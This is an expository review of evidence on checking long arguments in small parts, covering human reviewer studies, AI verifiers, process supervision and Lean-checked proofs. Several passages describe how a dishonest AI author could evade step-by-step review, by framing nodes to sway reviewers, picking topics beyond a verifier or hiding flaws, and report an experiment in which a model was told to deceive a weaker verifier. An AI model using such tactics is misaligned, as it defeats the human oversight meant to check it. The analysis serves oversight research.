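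Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may not think of causes missing from the tree. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and, for example, count an ignition fault under "other engine problems". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

Each of these problems would need a different remedy in an argument network. Reviewers who don't think of missing causes could write their own list before they see the author's. Clearer definitions would help reviewers who are unsure where a cause belongs. Reviewers who trust the author too much would need a warning that the author may be trying to get them to accept a false conclusion.

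Missing nodes matter most when an argument claims to cover every possibility. Suppose one assumption is that a program can fail in only six ways, and the rest of the network rules out each of them. The conclusion then depends on there being no seventh way, and the reviewer of that assumption faces the same problem as the mechanics. Barstad would ask reviewers whether a step lists everything it relies on, but the fault-tree results suggest that even experts will say "yes" too readily.

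Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when they saw it split into two. An author could exploit this by giving each benefit of a plan its own node and putting all the risks into one. Someone who reviews a later step about whether the benefits outweigh the risks may answer differently because of how the author divided them.

People also miss omissions when they read the reasoning of AI models. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people. Each person read one explanation of why the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers had checked that the original explanations had no errors, then added one error to some of them.

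| Change to the explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| An important premise or step removed | 39.4% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% |

Compared with the unchanged explanations, a missing step raised the share of readers who reported an error by 24 percentage points, while contradictions and invented details raised it by more than 50. Missing steps were also the most common error in explanations that AI models wrote on their own. The omissions were hard to notice even though these readers could see the whole explanation. But Park and colleagues asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People might notice more omissions if they were asked whether one conclusion follows from the listed premises alone.

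Readers also reported fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident, which is a reason to give nodes a fixed, neutral wording. They reported fewer errors when they agreed with the verdict, too. That fits Barstad's wish to hide the main conclusion from reviewers, although some readers may have disagreed with the verdict *because* they had found an error.

### Comparing parts with the whole

Some newer experiments do compare dividing a task with doing it all at once. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 233 people check factual claims against passages from Wikipedia. One claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty that extends the trading system to services and has all members of the World Trade Organization as parties. One group judged each claim in a single step, with all the passages on one page. Another group first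 judged three smaller facts, each with its own passages, and then the whole claim. Everyone then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own.

Working in steps did not improve people's accuracy overall, but it did help when the AI system's answer was wrong, perhaps because people who had already checked the smaller facts were harder to mislead. This finding rests on only three of the ten claims, because the AI system was right about the other seven. Another group that worked in steps also had to rate how useful each passage was, which was meant to make them read more carefully. They did worse, and He and colleagues suspect that the extra work overloaded them. Barstad's plan to ask several questions about each node could overload people in the same way.

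The study tested working in steps under favorable conditions. The researchers examined 40 claims that an AI model had divided into parts, found 15 that it had divided correctly, and picked the ten for their study from those. Each participant also judged all three parts of a claim and so could notice if they didn't fit together, which nobody could do in a network with many reviewers.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether laying out the steps as a graph helps people who can see all of them. In the experiment, 125 undergraduates each reviewed ten solutions to school maths problems, and nine of the ten solutions contained an error. Some students read the solutions as ordinary text. Others saw diagrams in which arrows led from the numbers in the problem through each calculation to the answer.

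| | Plain text | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the solution correctly | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| Found the wrong step | 66.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on the first row, so the second row is better evidence that the graph helped. The difference in time could be due to chance. The graph also came with coloured numbers, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps. Students who had these aids with ordinary text judged 80.6% of solutions correctly, which was not a statistically significant difference from the graph group. The experiment therefore shows that a clear layout helps people check a short argument, but it doesn't show that the arrows caused the improvement. It also doesn't support hiding the other steps from reviewers.

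*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with more than 420 participants. When an AI model was unsure how to answer a question, it divided the question into about nine subtasks. People answered the subtasks on which the model was less than 80% confident, and the model combined all the answers. The participants were answering questions, not reviewing arguments, but the results show how much depends on the way a task is divided.

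| Kind of question | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 |
| Facts to look up | +10 |
| Spotting deception (three sets of questions) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | −41.7 |

These figures come from only 122 questions in total, so each is very uncertain. The largest gain also had little to do with people, because the model passed them only 0.5% of the subtasks about long texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that dividing a question helps when its parts are independent.

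The deception questions, which required people to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, failed because the subtasks didn't cover the AI system's behaviour. If the conversation was about gardening, the model divided the question into subtasks about gardening. People could get every subtask right and still have no answer to the question. An argument network has the same flaw if its main conclusion answers a different question from the one being asked.

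### Longer arguments and better reviewers

These experiments all used much smaller networks than Barstad has in mind, and small error rates compound quickly as networks grow. At the best settings in Ought's experiment, 10 of 24 true claims survived an average of about four steps. If the steps passed or failed independently, each had about an 81% chance of passing. Ought hoped to move on to trees five levels deep, which would have about 150 steps with the same number of branches at each level. For four out of five true claims to survive in such a tree, each step would have to pass 99.85% of the time.

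That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because one vague claim can make several steps fail together. The author can also rewrite and resubmit a rejected step. But a dishonest author can do the same with an invalid step until a version passes.

The low rate of false acceptance may not hold for long arguments either. Ought's experts had only about four steps to hide a flaw in, and one of the 25 false claims still passed at the strictest settings. An AI system making an argument with thousands of steps has many more places to hide a flaw.

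Trained reviewers should do better than most of these participants. Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public, who often lacked the knowledge the science questions required, and Barnes and Christiano had to screen out careless judges before their debates worked. The mechanics' results show that expertise helps people notice what is missing but doesn't solve the problem. None of these studies measured the same reviewers before and after training, so they don't show how much practice would reduce the disagreements that troubled Ought.

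A better experiment would assign the same arguments at random to people who judge single steps and to people who read the whole, and give both groups the same total working time. Some of the arguments would contain known errors, including missing premises. The arguments would also need to be long, so judging them would take a lot of work. With 200 arguments of 150 steps each, five judgements per step and three minutes per judgement, the group judging single steps would need 7,500 hours.

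## Experiments with language models that check arguments step by step

Language models can judge far more steps than people have time for, and Barstad's design depends on this. A working system would need models that can turn prose into explicit premises and steps, find a wrong step, judge one part of an argument without seeing the rest, and predict what a reviewer would say. Researchers have tested all four abilities, mostly for other purposes. Models do well when answers are easy to check but poorly when experts disagree.

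### Turning prose into premises and steps

Most written arguments leave out a premise. For example, someone might argue that destroying human embryos is unethical because it is wrong to kill innocent human beings intentionally. The conclusion follows only with the further premise that a human embryo is an innocent human being. In *DeepA2*, Betz and Richardson (2021) trained a small language model to supply such premises and write out the whole argument.

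To make the training texts, the researchers used a program that built a valid argument from templates, then obscured it by leaving out premises, adding irrelevant sentences and rewording the rest. On texts about subjects that were not in its training data, the model reconstructed valid arguments 70% of the time. The researchers checked validity by having the model translate its premises and conclusion into logical formulas, which a theorem prover then tested to see whether the conclusion followed. Nearly every text had at least one valid argument among several reconstructions.

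The test texts were easier than real prose, because each came from a valid argument that the model could recover. The theorem prover checked only the formulas, so a bad translation could make an invalid argument pass. The model had also learned to turn any text into a valid argument, even when the reasoning was fallacious. That is charitable to the author, but a reviewer who sees only the repaired version won't learn that the original reasoning was flawed.

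A text can also have several valid reconstructions. Betz and Richardson give a second one for the embryo argument, with the added premise that killing a human embryo is wrong if killing innocent human beings is. The first version includes an assumption about what an embryo is, which a reviewer can consider directly, while the second hides the same question inside a conditional. An AI system optimizing for a high score would choose whichever version more reviewers accept.

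AI systems have become much better at formal logic since 2021, but their record with ordinary prose is weaker. In the fact-checking study by He and colleagues, an AI model divided fewer than half of the claims correctly. This test was stricter than DeepA2's because the parts had to match the original claim as well as fit together logically. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model sometimes divided a question into subtasks that missed its point. Current models are more likely to lose the meaning of an argument than to make a mistake in its logic.

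### Finding the first wrong step

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on people's judgements of single steps, a method called process supervision. People labelled about 800,000 steps in an AI model's solutions to competition maths problems. The trained model then estimated the probability that each step in a new solution was right, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score the solution.

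For each of 500 test problems, the researchers generated many solutions and chose the one with the highest score. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the scores came from a model trained only on whether final answers were right, and 69.6% when the researchers chose the most common answer. Scoring each solution by the step least likely to be correct, which resembles the weakest-link rule, worked almost as well as multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

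A model can pick the best of many solutions without being able to find the errors in the others. ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues published in December 2024, tests whether models can find such errors. For each of 3,400 solutions to maths problems, a model must identify the first wrong step or classify the whole solution as correct. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and a model that passes every solution gets zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9.

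Those models are now old, and newer tests are harder. Hard2Verify, from October 2025, uses leading models' solutions to recent competition problems, and people spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. But the mistakes in all these tests come from models' attempts to answer correctly. An AI system working to get a false conclusion accepted could try many wrong steps and keep the one that checkers miss.

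Philosophy offers short arguments in which the flaw is easy to misplace. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, include this one:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, but it is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral claims. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated its strength between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because a report of someone's moral belief is not itself a moral claim. Another critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. All three experts rated its strength 1 out of 1.

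Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. It responded to the word "ought" but didn't work out what the premise asserts. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much reasoning. Showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes. The argument being critiqued has three short lines and no technical terms, and an argument network could contain many steps like it.

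### Judging parts in separate contexts

Researchers can't easily guarantee that a person has seen only one part of an argument. Some of Ought's judges, for example, worked on several steps of the same argument. A researcher can easily limit a language model to one part by starting each question in a new context, because the model receives only the text in its context.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for a model to answer questions such as whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the first, called chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in one context. In the second, it stayed in one context but wrote its reasoning as smaller questions and answers. In the third, it answered each smaller question in a new context, then combined the answers. For example, it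 might answer how big a Great Dane is in one context and how big a kangaroo's pouch is in another, with no mention of Scooby-Doo in either.

The researchers tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions from four collections. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, and tried prompts with misleading features, such as an answer suggested by the user.

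| | Chain of thought | Smaller questions, one context | Smaller questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changed after mistakes were inserted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with misleading prompts (percentage points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Separate contexts lowered accuracy in all four collections, by between 3.4 and 5.3 percentage points, but made the model much harder to mislead. Subtracting the losses in the last row from the ordinary scores leaves about 78% for separate contexts and 75% for chain of thought. Separation provided the protection, since dividing the question within one context made the model easier to mislead. This supports Barstad's wish to keep reviewers from knowing what an argument is leading to, at least when someone is trying to influence them.

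In the second row, the model using chain of thought usually gave the same answer after someone put mistakes into its reasoning, so the written steps can't have mainly determined that answer. This is a problem for anyone who checks a model's reasoning in order to trust its answer. An argument network avoids it because the steps only have to support the conclusion.

Splitting can lower scores by far more than four points, as it did with the science questions in the study by Xu and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues point out that arguments are easier to judge in context, which is a reason to expect some loss. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should do whatever produces the most good overall, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. The objection is sensible if Alice hasn't dealt with such cases, but nearly irrelevant if she has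 limited her claim to finite amounts. A reviewer who sees Bob's objection without Alice's exact claim can't tell which is true, so a node needs to include every qualification that affects its step, even one from a distant part of the network.

### Letting the checker ask questions

A checker that can ask for more detail doesn't depend on the author to decide what it sees. Zhang and colleagues proved theorems about a person questioning a language model, and also ran simulations in which a second model took the person's place. One model, the prover, answered a question and listed supporting claims. The other, the verifier, could accept the argument, reject it, or challenge its weakest part. After a challenge, the prover could defend its answer or change it.

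The researchers tested whether answers that the verifier accepted without change were right more often than the rest. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many academic subjects. The first two columns of figures in the table are for the prover's initial answers.

| Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
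|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 94% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 | 97% | 91% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 15% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 59% | 31% |

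On the science questions, the first two verifiers were good at separating right answers from wrong ones, although they did not accept a third or more of the right ones. The Gemini prover made only eight mistakes, too few to judge its verifier well. The exchanges hardly improved the answers. Sonnet started with 151 right answers and finished with 147, and GPT-5.4 went from 153 to 154. The verifier's acceptance was mainly useful for deciding which answers to trust.

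On Humanity's Last Exam, the same Haiku verifier accepted 32% of wrong answers and only 25% of right ones, so its acceptance was no reason to trust an answer. The difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. If so, it had the same problem as Yudkowsky's assistants who know only algebra. Asking questions helps a checker that can recognise a bad reply, and Haiku apparently couldn't. The stronger verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but still accepted 37% of the wrong ones. The model being checked also differed, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the verifier.

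The researchers also tested deliberate deception on the science questions. They gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 exchanges. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18, but the increase could be chance.

These rates, 6% and 9%, are lower than the 15% of sincere mistakes that Haiku accepted. Sonnet probably made its sincere mistakes on the hardest questions, which were hard for Haiku too, whereas the deception test used every question. A dishonest system that could choose its topic would choose a hard one. The two sets of instructions also cover only a few of the ways to deceive, and a system trained to get past Haiku might do much better.

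### Predicting what people will say

The dataset from Cooper and colleagues tests something close to the predictions that Barstad's design relies on. It contains 951 critiques of arguments about philosophy, politics, AI safety and other subjects, with experts' ratings of each critique. Models are given the argument and the critique and have to predict the ratings.

More capable models generally did better, but letting them reason before answering usually didn't help. One weakness of the dataset is that good and bad critiques differ in style. Models wrote many of the weak critiques, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising who wrote a critique. Emery Cooper also rated nearly every critique, so the main test measures how well a model predicts one person's ratings. Barstad wants predictions about particular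 people, but would need them for many people.

People can give an argument similar overall ratings while disagreeing about its strength and centrality. Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which voters can support as many candidates as they like. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. The expert who rated the critique strongest thought the point it addressed was less central than two of the others did. Strength and centrality are hard to separate, so Cooper and colleagues recommend using only the product of the two. Similarly, if Barstad's programs include several narrow questions about each node, some of the answers may be harder to predict than the reviewer's overall verdict.

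*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

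Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researcher's preference on 60% of the 92 pairs, the highest score of any model. The lowest score was about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, luck could easily move a score by ten points either way. Fable 5 was therefore narrowly above chance, and the other models were no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match 77% of the preferences.

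The human figure of 77% also needs care, because it describes the clearest cases, after researchers had discussed them in pairs. Before discussion, researchers judging proposals on the same topic agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose clearly above chance only after discussion, and only for judgements they were very confident in. Choosing pairs of proposals with a large difference in scores raised it further.

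In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss their judgements. The reply conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader pointed out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models couldn't search the web.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score worst. Barstad could test for this with little effort and ignore predictions that depend on the order of the text. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the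 question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared one. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs, but it is another case in which hiding context helped.

Fable 5 predicted the preferred proposal almost as often when it scored proposals one at a time (58% of pairs) as when it saw both together (60%). It was the only model that more reasoning helped in both formats, by 12 points in each.

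Newer models were not reliably better at this task than older ones. Baig and colleagues tested models released over most of a year, starting in about October 2025, and apart from Fable 5, even the latest did no better than guessing.

Predicting a reviewer's verdict on one step should be easier in some ways than predicting which proposal a researcher will prefer. To choose between proposals, a researcher has to guess how well a technique will work and weigh importance against novelty and feasibility. Differences in these guesses and priorities caused 44% of the disagreements among researchers, and two people can weigh such things differently without either being wrong. Whether a conclusion follows from three listed premises, however, has a right answer, and a model that can work it out can usually predict what careful reviewers will say. Another 17% of disagreements arose because someone had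 misread a proposal, which should happen less often with a step of a few lines.

Steps are harder to predict than proposal pairs in another way, because rejections may be rare. A coin flip gets half of the proposal pairs right, so any score well above 50% means that the model has learned something. But if reviewers reject only one step in a hundred, a program that always predicts "agree" is right 99% of the time and never finds a bad step. A test for argument networks would have to report how many of the rejections a program predicts and how many accepted steps it wrongly marks as rejected.

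### Using models in place of people

Experiments with language models are much weaker evidence when people, rather than models, will do the reviewing. A model doesn't get tired or bored, can read a long contract in seconds, and doesn't have to answer to anyone if it approves a bad argument. Zhang and colleagues say that their simulations therefore can't be used to estimate how reliably a person would carry out each check.

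Five judgements from one model are also less independent than five judgements from different people. Copies of a model have the same gaps in knowledge, so they may all miss the same invalid step. Asking the same model again mostly removes random errors, but a person with different training might find an error that the model would miss every time.

Simulations are still a cheap way to find faults in a procedure before testing it on people. The results on Humanity's Last Exam revealed one such fault, which is that a checker's acceptance of an argument is no evidence that the argument is correct when the subject is beyond the checker. People who lack the necessary knowledge could fail in the same way, and a study with only easy questions would not reveal the problem.

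Zhang and colleagues propose a human study to compare checking a whole claim at once with making small checks in the same total time. To test whether asking questions helps, they would give one group making small checks all its evidence in advance and let another request evidence as needed. They would also record what each person checked and why they stopped. If people rejected more true claims in longer reviews, the researchers could use these records to tell whether evidence was missing or people made mistakes with the evidence they had.

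## Computer-checked mathematics built from small lemmas

People and language models both sometimes accept a step that doesn't follow. Formal mathematics comes closest to ruling this out, because a program checks every step, as it did for the proof of the four-color theorem.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean and similar software are called proof assistants. Lean builds each proof out of smaller ones. It treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check the result, a program only has to confirm that the parts fit together, whatever A and B are about.

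Hardly anyone writes proofs in that much detail. Authors give short commands, such as "simplify this" or "use that lemma" (a lemma is a small result that helps to prove a larger one), and software works out the rest. The finished proof then goes to the kernel, a small program that checks every step from scratch, so nobody has to trust the author or that software. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Lean's developers also recommend running proofs through checkers written by other people, in the hope that two programs won't share a bug.

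This design satisfies most of the conditions the guarantee depends on. A proof can use only results that Lean has already accepted, so no claim can support itself. Each name refers to a single definition, so "prime" can't change its meaning halfway through. In the "proof" that 2 = 1, the author would have to prove that a − b isn't zero before dividing by it. But Lean can't check whether the main conclusion answers the question someone asked.

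### One blueprint from start to finish

A Lean proof needs far more detail than a published one, so people often divide the work. Many projects use a blueprint, a web page that breaks the proof into definitions and lemmas in ordinary language and shows their dependencies in a graph. Colours show which lemmas are ready to work on and which are finished. A blueprint is very close to an argument network, except that people write the proof of each node and a program checks it.

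In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao released a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of lists of 0s and 1s, such as 0110. Lists are added position by position, counting 1 + 1 as 0. A set is closed if adding any two of its members gives a member of the set. The theorem is about sets that are close to closed. If adding the members of a set A in pairs gives at most K times as many lists as A contains, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a closed set no larger than A.

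Tao and Yaël Dillies set up a blueprint within days, and volunteers claimed lemmas in an online chat. One lemma was that a certain kind of distance between two random quantities is never negative. By an earlier lemma, the gap between their entropies, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is at most twice this distance. A volunteer could prove the new lemma from the earlier one knowing only that a gap can't be negative, without understanding entropy or what the distance was for.

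Roughly two dozen people took part. They finished formalizing the 33-page paper in three weeks, before its authors had submitted it to a journal, according to a post quoted in *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. When another mathematician later reduced the exponent from 12 to 11, contributors changed the number in the Lean code, saw which proofs no longer worked, and repaired only those.

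A formal proof can also help an author who can't keep the whole argument in mind. In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen but still had doubts about. Scholze said one of his main difficulties had been keeping all the objects in the proof in his head at once. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the project, worried that he would spend two years on it and then hear that everyone already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. Within six months, the team confirmed the part that worried Scholze, and it finished the rest in July 2022.

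### What people still have to read

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives an example of a statement that looks right but isn't. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

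People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Experts nearly misstated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which encodes information about the primes, equals zero only at certain points, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the Lean definition assigns one there. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis did not exclude the point 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned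 value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the real hypothesis was true. The value is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm, and the current version excludes the point anyway.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and says the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it does.

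People also have to check the assumptions. Lean lets an author declare any claim as an axiom, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Both are easy to detect, because one command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Most of the mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

The checker can have bugs too. The Collatz conjecture is the claim that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it's even or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you will always reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, made with AI assistance, that passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but Kumar's check used a week-old version. Lean's developers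 fixed the kernel an hour after someone reported the bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker helps, although someone who knows the bugs in both can still get past them.

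Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that a fault in the compiler could still cause errors, so there is also a version in another programming language. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so confidence in the new checker still depends partly on the old one.

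### How people reviewed the AI proofs of 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all these checks. The table combines the Lean and Mathlib communities' account with the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Mathlib is the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
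| Does the statement mean the Riemann hypothesis? | It is the definition in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools found that the theorem matched the one in Mathlib. |
| Does it use extra assumptions? | It depends only on the three standard axioms. |
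| Could the checker be wrong? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. |

Nanoda took 28 minutes to check the exported proof on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The release also proves a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. To trust all of it, a person has to read about twenty lines and the definitions they use.

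The day Alpöge released the proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading Masullo's proof for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had reported problems with it. Checkers confirmed Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean within a day, but months of expert reading had not settled whether Masullo's proof, written in ordinary mathematics, was right.

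The checks didn't provide an explanation of the proof. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) says that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. He puts the unpublished prose version at more than 250,000 pages, whereas Landymore reported 60,000. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a much shorter version, whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. An AI system's first network for a claim may likewise be much longer than necessary.

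On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page paper and Lean code proving that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. The audit site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean code, and two checkers accepted it. Human experts have also worked through the mathematics. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote his own account of the faster method that OpenAI had published in October and added an explicit algorithm (Shpilka, 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*).

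One important consequence was not in the code. On the way to its main result, the paper proves that deciding whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a fixed amount of work per item. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians recognised this as the answer to a question from the 1970s, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed. A program can therefore verify every node in a proof without anyone realising that one of them is a major discovery. OpenAI's code proved the claim about lists for one specialised model of computation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a formal proof that connects this model to the standard circuits in the original question.

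A proof's paper and its Lean code may contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Someone argues that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, so the wrong argument appeared to have been checked.

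Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and has a different proof. The Lean code still proves the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. But the code doesn't certify the paper's intermediate results, so anyone who wants to use one of them has to check it separately. Similarly, when an argument network comes with a readable summary, reviewers' approval of the network doesn't extend to the summary.

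### Long proofs that people reviewed in parts

Mathematicians were dividing up long proofs well before computers could check them. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that no human had fully understood it. Referees reviewed the articles separately, so someone refereeing one article could not have been expected to notice that another was missing. Project leaders announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished, but one large part had no complete proof until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published one of more than 1,200 pages in 2004.

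In October 2026, the company Axiom released a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They worked from a blueprint with 100 milestones (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). Most of the errors the work exposed in the published articles were minor, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. The theorem is true, but the published proof was wrong, so Axiom took another route (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026).

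The referees had therefore approved some invalid steps, but the main conclusion was right. This is encouraging for review in parts, though it is only one case, and the authors were trying to find the truth. An author who wanted to get a false conclusion accepted would not choose errors so easy to repair.

Axiom's version has its own weakness in the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that Buzzard says are crucial to its statement. He hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked carefully that the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups are right. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom could prove it. If a definition had left out a real group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem would be false. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition that lets in groups that don't belong on the list, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

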